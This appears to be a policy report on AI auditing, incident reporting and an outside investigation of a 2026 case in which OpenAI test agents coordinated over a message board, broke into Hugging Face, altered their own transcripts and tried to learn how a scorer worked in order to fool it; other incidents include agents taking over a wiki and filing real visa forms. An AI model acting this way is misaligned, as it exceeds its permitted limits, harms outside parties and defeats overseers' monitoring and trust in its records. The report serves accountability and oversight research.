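Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can reply that Gujarat's factories hired auditors who had little to lose, while an IVO could lose its licence. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out not to have had acceptable protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems even when its client would rather it didn't. The provision might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable defect to protect themselves, which would make their reports less useful, but that seems a smaller danger than leaving problems unreported.

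How well the threat works depends on how many clients the IVO has. Suppose it has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and an honest but unfavourable report will certainly lose it one of them. A lenient report keeps the client but carries a chance *q* that the Under Secretary later discovers the leniency and revokes the licence, which would cost the IVO all *n*. Counting only its income, the IVO does better by being lenient if

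*q* × *n* < 1

If an IVO has ten clients, a 10% chance of discovery is enough to remove the advantage of leniency. With three clients, the chance must be 33%. An IVO with only one client risks losing just the fee it would lose by being honest, so only certain discovery would remove the advantage. Many IVOs could be in that position because there are so few very large developers. Professional pride, other lines of business and the fear of lawsuits would all encourage honesty, but the formula suggests that licensing works worst in such a small market.

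If a central body assigned IVOs to developers, an IVO would not lose a client by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of losing its licence would then give it a reason to do so. Congress could therefore keep the licensing system but stop developers from choosing their own IVOs. It could also require a random sample of assessments to be repeated, which the July bill's list of licensing rules does not mention. The bill does ask the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on whether IVOs remain independent of the AI industry. Those reports may reveal a problem, but only after it has developed.

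American accounting offers a partial precedent. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of audit firms' work and can fine or bar them. Companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on this board. Nat Purser, US policy director at Brundage's organisation, AVERI, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but also wanted some improvements to the text. Longtime advocates of AI audits thus seem to consider licensed verifiers workable even when developers pay them.

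### Insurance as an alternative

Another reply is to rely on people who lose money when an audit is wrong. An insurer that covers a developer's liability pays if the developer causes harm, so it has a reason to send strict auditors and charge more for bad practices. The higher premium also penalizes the developer for a bad audit without a decision by a politician or official. The SAFE AI Act could strengthen this mechanism, since developers who are liable for harm their models cause to third parties have more reason to buy insurance.

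Insurers limit how much they will pay. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion in damage, the insurer bears 2% of the loss. It will therefore look carefully for faults that lead to ordinary claims, but has much less reason to look for those that lead to catastrophes. The developer may not be able to pay the rest, in which case neither has enough incentive to prevent the accidents that frontier laws are mainly about. An insurer also has to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and may prefer to exclude them. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide these requests quickly and to require the frontier companies they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks.

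Insurers have no duty to tell the public what their auditors find, and a developer that dislikes an insurer's terms can look for another insurer or, if the law allows it, go uninsured. If governments made insurance compulsory, insurers could together stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it, which is close to a regulator's power to forbid. Developers would also have a new reason to look for a lenient insurer.

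## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate a serious incident while its own staff were still working out what had happened. The investigators could only report what they found. They published their terms, a dated account of their visits and many of their own mistakes, so readers can see how OpenAI's consent shaped the work.

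### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In the test, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents worked in isolated environments, without some of the usual safeguards because OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available.

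Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but on 8 July agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. They also reached the internet, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed there, and used them to start breaking into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

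Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the test, and a day later OpenAI had evidence that its agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July. By the end of that week other AI executives wanted to know more, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating.

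### The terms of the investigation

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

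OpenAI agreed to the narrower kind of investigation on 29 July. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would spend two days at OpenAI and answer seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the incident. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement left out METR's questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

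OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure and whether they had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

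The rules that election observation organisations agreed in 2005 give a sense of how restrictive this was.

| What election observers require of a host | What Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access to every stage of the process | A fixed period and seven questions, with no access to the research model and no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| No say in who the observers are | OpenAI invited the investigators |
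| No nondisclosure agreement | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work |
| No interference in publication | Several rounds of redactions and feedback, and at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning |
| No money from the host | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models |

An election observation mission would have had to refuse these terms, but a developer has trade secrets to protect, and OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the excerpts in the public report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts. In the public version, they paraphrased some of the excerpts they did not quote and marked the paraphrases.

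The terms were arguably better than those METR had accepted a year earlier. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its open models for dangerous uses. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the review to OpenAI for approval. In 2026 the investigators secured the right to describe their terms, and they opened their report with a statement on whether it omitted anything important that they could not mention in the text. Such a statement can warn readers of a serious omission without revealing what was omitted. Readers still don't get the missing information, however, and one of the redactions the report acknowledges concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model in the attack.

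### How two days became six

On their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how much was missing.

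OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August, and they found a way to estimate how much activity was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

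OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and collected about 1,200 transcripts. The investigators returned on 15 and 16 August to study them. This time they matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection. If those agents had written only 90% of the messages, the chance of matching so many would have been about one in 3,000.

This is a good way to check a host's records because it tests one set against another, but both sets came from OpenAI. To hide some agents, OpenAI would have had to remove their transcripts, their messages, and other agents' replies to those messages. That would have been difficult to do well in two weeks, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried.

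The extra visits changed the findings. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says that the investigators discovered only on the second-to-last day that the agents had tried to falsify their own records. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of what the agents were trying to achieve also "shifted greatly" during the last visit. A report based on the two days originally planned would have missed some of the most important facts, and the investigators had no right to the other four days.

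### What the investigators found

OpenAI staff had already revealed the message board in a conference talk on 5 August. The investigators added details of its scale. About 1,200 agents used the main board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

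Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched for any that had considered warning a human and found between three and six, but none of these sent a warning. Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information.

The investigators also gave a different explanation for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's first account, which was that the models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test's solution. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could work out the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents did not submit these answers because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly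 to learn how such a scorer worked so that they could fool it.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their apparently mistaken belief that someone was checking deterred this simple form of cheating but led them to attempt a much more harmful one, an example of displacement of method.

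Cotra had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, perhaps to steal an answer key. Cotra studies AI risk and had followed the public reports, so most other people were probably just as mistaken. The investigation clearly informed the public, whether or not it changed OpenAI's behaviour.

### Gaps, forgeries and an unreliable assistant

The records were still incomplete after the third visit. Some agents had communicated through other channels, and many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the activity on the main board during the week they studied.

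Agents had falsified some of the surviving records, altering entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The alterations the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control over the systems it ran on. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had edited the messages before they were copied, but could not rule it out. Election observers also have to deal with forged records, though the forgers usually work for one of the parties. Here neither the developer nor the investigators wanted the records altered, so even a fully cooperative developer could have handed over misleading evidence.

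The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. More time on site would have helped, but no realistic amount would have been enough to read everything.

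The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages. One of its early charts left out a large amount of data, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. When an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they are not confident that they would have caught them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", and Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, also reports the investigators' warning that their dependence on Sol could weaken it.

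Some findings depend on Sol more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes mostly from a simple text search for transcripts that mentioned the board, while the figure of 700 attackers comes from Sol's classification of what each agent was doing. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker still, because it depends on Sol not having missed many cases. In the search for agents that considered warning a human, Sol flagged ten cases, and at least four were false alarms. Checking those ten could not tell the investigators how many others Sol had missed.

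### The wish to be invited back

METR did not take a fee, but Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that it relies on good working relationships with AI companies. They were also aware of the risk of discouraging developers from calling in investigators after future incidents. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI's feedback also went beyond confidential information, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

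The footnote does not identify the passages affected. The bias probably favours OpenAI, since an investigator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism and little reason to exaggerate it. Readers can therefore largely trust the damaging findings, apart from the technical limits, but have less reason to rely on the report's praise for OpenAI's openness or the absence of harsher comments. Kelley found the same bias towards leniency among election monitors.

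Gujarat's payment rules would not remove this pressure if the company still decided whom to admit, because investigators would still need its goodwill. Someone other than the developer would have to control access as well as payment. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing the problem, which at least lets readers take it into account.

### Did OpenAI get credit for an inquiry it controlled?

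Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praise OpenAI for inviting three independent researchers, whom they describe as among the most respected in their field. They object that a company with a strong interest in the result "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", as well as what to do about the findings. Harsher critics accused OpenAI of enjoying the good publicity of an independent inquiry without giving up control of it.

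The investigators reply that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming during an unusually busy period, and that the exercise sets an "excellent precedent", though they do not claim that their terms were ideal. Cotra also agrees with part of the criticism, and wrote when the report came out that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer access. Arnold and Llerena's opinion piece, *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, calls for an agency that can investigate AI incidents fully. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what independent researchers should do while no such agency exists. Accepting poor terms may make those terms look adequate, but refusing them leaves the public dependent on the company's own account.

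The charge of legitimation would be strongest if people had come to trust OpenAI more than the investigation justified. OpenAI's report accurately describes the outside work as an assessment of "model behavior", although a hurried reader could easily assume that the investigators had also approved the planned repairs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported the restricted dates and listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. Jackson and Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". OpenAI's reputation seems to have gained little, at least among people who read the news closely, partly because the investigators had been so open about their terms. Customers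 and officials who heard only that independent experts had investigated might have formed a better opinion of OpenAI, but press coverage cannot show whether they did.

It is too early to say whether the precedent is a good one. The next developer with a serious incident could treat OpenAI's terms as a minimum and offer more, or it could offer two days and seven questions, point out that METR had welcomed this before, and decline to extend the visit. Other investigators could most easily insist on the redaction statement and the right to describe the terms, because an honest developer would lose very little by agreeing to them.

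### What OpenAI reported itself

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. That report drew partly on the investigation, but the investigators did not see it before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to 20 July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 communicating and 700 attacking |
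| Main purpose of the attack | To find solutions to the test | To learn how to fool the scorer |
| Altered records | No observed effect on the logs that graders or monitors see | Altered entries in about 7% of transcripts |
| Warnings that OpenAI missed | Late May, 27 June and early July | Largely out of scope |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Described up to 19 July | Out of scope after 13 July |
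| Planned repairs | Described at length | Out of scope |

OpenAI itself reported the facts that reflect worst on its management. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. Early in July, the agents' activity caused the same service to fail, and staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

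The outside investigators asked about the conduct of the agents but not about the decisions of the people running the test. An election mission with a similar mandate would investigate ballot stuffing but not the officials responsible for preventing it. OpenAI's candour about the warnings it missed partly fills this gap, but no outsider has checked whether its list is complete.

The two accounts of the motive overlap. OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the evaluator, and the investigators found that some agents were looking for solutions at Hugging Face. But the difference in emphasis affects the remedy, because better protection for answer keys would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive whoever was checking them.

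The conflict over altered records is harder to resolve. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the investigators found tampering in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they took those transcripts to be the real record. OpenAI's monitors may read a different log. If they read the same one, the problem is serious, because OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on AI monitors that examine agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor with enough access could test that claim, but the investigators' terms didn't allow them to.

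Hugging Face provided a check that did not depend on OpenAI's consent. It had its own records of the attack and published a detailed technical account on 29 July. The transcripts that the outside investigators later examined matched Hugging Face's account of when it had shut the agents out. Most election observers and AI auditors have no such independent record, and neither would anyone investigating an incident that stayed inside a developer's own network.

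### Did the investigation change what OpenAI did?

OpenAI took its most drastic measures before the investigators arrived. It reported shutting down the research model's entire family by 23 July, apart from one little-used version that it found later, and stopped all training of the model on 25 July. The outside investigation was agreed four days later, so it could have caused these measures only if OpenAI already expected it. Hugging Face's announcement, the alarm inside OpenAI and the public demands for details are more likely causes.

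Later changes are harder to attribute to the investigation. Axios reported that by the end of August, OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. Knowing that a critical report was coming may have contributed, but OpenAI had also spent a month learning how badly its controls had failed. The investigators' clearest influence was on what OpenAI knew, because their questions about missing data led it to measure how much was missing and assemble a much fuller set of transcripts.

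OpenAI agreed to admit outside investigators within nine days of linking its agents to the attack, and four weeks later it let them publish findings that embarrassed it. Such an investigation is therefore possible despite trade secrets. But we can't tell from a single case how often developers would agree to one, or whether the prospect of an investigation makes them more careful.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to agree. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so turning away outsiders would have looked suspicious. A developer whose agents damage only its own systems is under much less pressure. OpenAI was in that position after a near miss at the beginning of July, when it knew that something had taken over an internal service and no other company had reported an attack. An outside investigation then might have prevented what followed. Nobody had a reason to ask for one,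 because the public did not know about the problem and the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' messages meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

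## What incident reports and public ratings have led to so far

California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Neither the announcement nor the lawsuit depended on the state's incident-reporting law.

### Who had to be told about the attack

California officials decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena (2026) had warned of this possibility in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

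Because the attack injured nobody, only the law's clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet would be that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the attack did limited financial damage. It was also unclear in July whether the agents had hidden anything. A month later, the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified records and tried to fool their graders, which greatly strengthens the evidence of deception. California still did not treat the attack as reportable, perhaps because of the risk condition.

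Officials might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and OpenAI had already published a summary voluntarily.

OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the duty to report applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the attack, but a version of the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available. If the attack was reportable only because Sol was involved, a developer might not have to report a similar attack by unreleased models alone, even though these are often its most capable.

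There was no general duty to report the attack to the US federal government. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require notice when certain personal data leaks. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there is no leak, no effect on investors and no harm to consumers.

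### From publicity to a lawsuit

In August, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to set stricter cybersecurity standards.

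OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the attack, but it also had a commercial reason to support regulation. According to one expert, such rules could hold back competitors that cannot easily absorb the cost (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI was already paying for stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that made its rivals pay too would reduce its disadvantage. The rule could still be good, but OpenAI's support for it is weak evidence that publicity changed the company's priorities.

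In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Bonta already had some influence over the company because it had made binding security commitments in 2025 to get approval for its corporate restructuring, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Later that month, a nonprofit law group filed a suit in a California court over what Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes as hundreds of rogue agents.

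Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI and was unhappy with the response, and the state sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company had responded to the subpoena with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Neither has a threshold like SB 53's. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay civil penalties.

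The notice to the AI Office is the only one of these steps that a reporting law may have required. OpenAI had to answer the subpoenas, but Bonta could investigate without a mandatory incident report because the attack was already public. The state then drew on OpenAI's own publications for its case. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had listed several such warnings in its August report.

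The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $2,500. If it counted only the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly told the state it had lost control of agents in testing, the total would be at most about $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Penalties for OpenAI's public promises about safety, if a court found them misleading, could be far larger than those for the break-in itself. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual misleading communications. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter more than either penalty.

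OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying and disclosing its agents' misbehaviour.

The aftermath shows that *a* in the deterrence condition, the chance that someone acts on a report, can be high once a serious incident is public. It is probably much lower for incidents that stay inside the developer's own systems. Nobody will know how large the loss is until the court rules.

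### Who found the other incidents of 2026

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

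TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another.

At Anthropic, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications there, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026) discusses both incidents in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

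Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. UK government testers reported a separate case. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

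The table lists these incidents by who found them and how they became known. Dashes mark missing details.

| Incident | Who found it | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days after the break-in ended for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | The researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Months |
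| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, June | — | The government heard in September | About 3 months |
| OpenAI's published cases, mostly May and June | — | OpenAI, by mid-October | Up to about 5 months for most |
| Anthropic model files visa forms, May and August | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic, in October | 2 to 5 months |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip, July | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic, in October | 2 to 3 months |
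| Anthropic models break into outside systems during four tests | — | Anthropic, from 30 July to 9 September | — |
| Separate case involving an Anthropic model | UK government testers | The testers | — |
| Meta model enters another company's systems | — | Meta confirmed it by August | — |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | — | Google confirmed it by September | — |

People outside the companies found some of the most important cases. In the wiki case, neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office detected anything before the outside researchers did. A law that requires developers to report what they discover cannot help with cases they miss.

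The false police tip shows why a short reporting deadline can achieve less than it seems to. Anthropic took two months or more to notice the tip, then notified the police within a week or two. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company could take just as long to tell the police and still meet the deadline. The police criticised the whole delay. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened most of it, but better monitoring might have.

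The table also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or that a developer kept quiet, and there may be many of these. If the figure in California's complaint is right, OpenAI told the state about at least 80 losses of control but had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, though, and some of the 80 may have been trivial.

For the same reason, nobody should rank developers by how many incidents they have disclosed. Such a ranking would place a company that never looked for incidents far above one that monitored well and reported honestly.

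METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond the task and used some deception. METR collected the incidents for a study in February and March 2026 and adds new ones as it finds them. The cases come from several companies, so the behaviour was not confined to one developer. The list can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because it omits the number of tasks agents carried out without trouble.

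METR published the study in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was one of four developers that had contributed internal models and non-public information, so it had good reason to know that agents could escape their test environments and cover their tracks. The study may have led OpenAI to take some precautions, but the company still missed three warnings from its own systems between late May and early July.

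### The White House asks for immediate disclosure

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's SI Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing.

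The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or security measures. Hoefer points out that the definition does not require an effect outside the company. The definition would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, the wiki and the visa forms. It should also cover the internet access that OpenAI's agents gained in late May, which SB 53 probably would not cover. The guidance also provides for reports of near misses.

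Congress has not passed a law to back the demand for immediate disclosure. The government can still pressure developers, because they want its contracts and goodwill. But a company that stays silent about a private incident is unlikely to lose either unless someone finds out.

### GovAI's diagnosis and recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that the public had learned about that year's incidents from independent researchers, developers, hacked companies and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It concludes that these laws do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent people investigate them, or that other companies learn from them. The EU, for instance, received a notice about Hugging Face but does not require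 an outside investigation.

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.
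7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these respond directly to the events of July, when Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and the outside investigators had incomplete records and needed OpenAI's permission.

Even if California's 15-day reporting deadline had covered near misses, the attack might still have happened. If OpenAI had discovered the takeover of its internal service on 1 July, it would have had until 16 July to report it, three days after the break-in ended. A report on the 27 June warning would have been due on 12 July, during the break-in. Only the late May warning would have led to a report in good time. Someone at the state's emergency office would then have had to recognise the report's importance and persuade OpenAI to stop the test, since the office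 cannot order a developer to do so.

Near-miss reports are probably more useful for finding patterns over months than for stopping a particular attack. To help stop an attack, a law would need to set a much shorter reporting deadline for cases where an agent has escaped and may still be active, and give an official the authority to respond.

Widening the law also has a drawback. If a company runs millions of agent sessions, a broad definition of a near miss could produce thousands of reports on harmless oddities, and a small office could easily miss the serious ones. According to TNW, the EU unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when its powers took effect in August. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting an agency adjust the definition as it learns which events matter. They also favour periodic reports for less urgent cases. When a full report would interfere with an emergency response,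 they favour a simple notice first, with details later.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI systems, so there was little direct experience of how such rules worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in other industries where safety is critical. It compares, among other things, who receives the reports, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made.

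### Should a developer get protection for reporting early?

A candid incident report explains what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that this information is useful to people trying to prevent similar incidents, but also to anyone who wants to sue over the one reported. California's complaint shows that the risk of a lawsuit is real.

Suppose a company has discovered an incident that no outsider knows about. It will lose *R* if it reports the incident. If it says nothing, there is a chance *h* that others find out, in which case it loses *H*. A company that cares only about these losses will report if

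*R* < *h* × *H*

If *R* is 50 and *H* is 100, the company reports only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. Legal protection that cuts *R* to 20 lowers this threshold to 20%. Raising *H* to 250 instead, through heavier penalties for concealment, has the same effect.

Protecting companies that report incidents and penalizing those that conceal them differ in how much they encourage prevention. Suppose a precaution costs 30 and would prevent one incident. A company that would lose 50 after reporting the incident would save money by buying the precaution, but a company whose loss was reduced to 20 by protection would not. Protection therefore brings in more reports but can also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, which is the best argument against it. Penalties for concealment do not have that drawback, but they work only if someone can discover what the company hid.

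Lawmakers can limit the damage by protecting reports while keeping companies liable for any harm they caused. A court might, for instance, bar a plaintiff from using the report itself as evidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. The EU offers weaker protection. The European Commission states in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this would not necessarily stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

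American aviation has had a scheme of this kind since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA also removes names from the reports, which hides who wrote them because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had written an anonymous report. The developer making the report may also have cut corners itself.

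The incidents of 2026 do not settle whether companies need protection in order to report. OpenAI's disclosure in July is poor evidence that they will report without it, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and *h* was close to 1. Anthropic's report to the government about the visa applications is better evidence, because the State Department might never have worked out where they came from. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that report voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If OpenAI loses in court largely because of what it published, other developers may decide to publish less. They could also decide to publish more, since California is suing OpenAI partly over what it allegedly withheld.

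### Do public ratings change what companies do?

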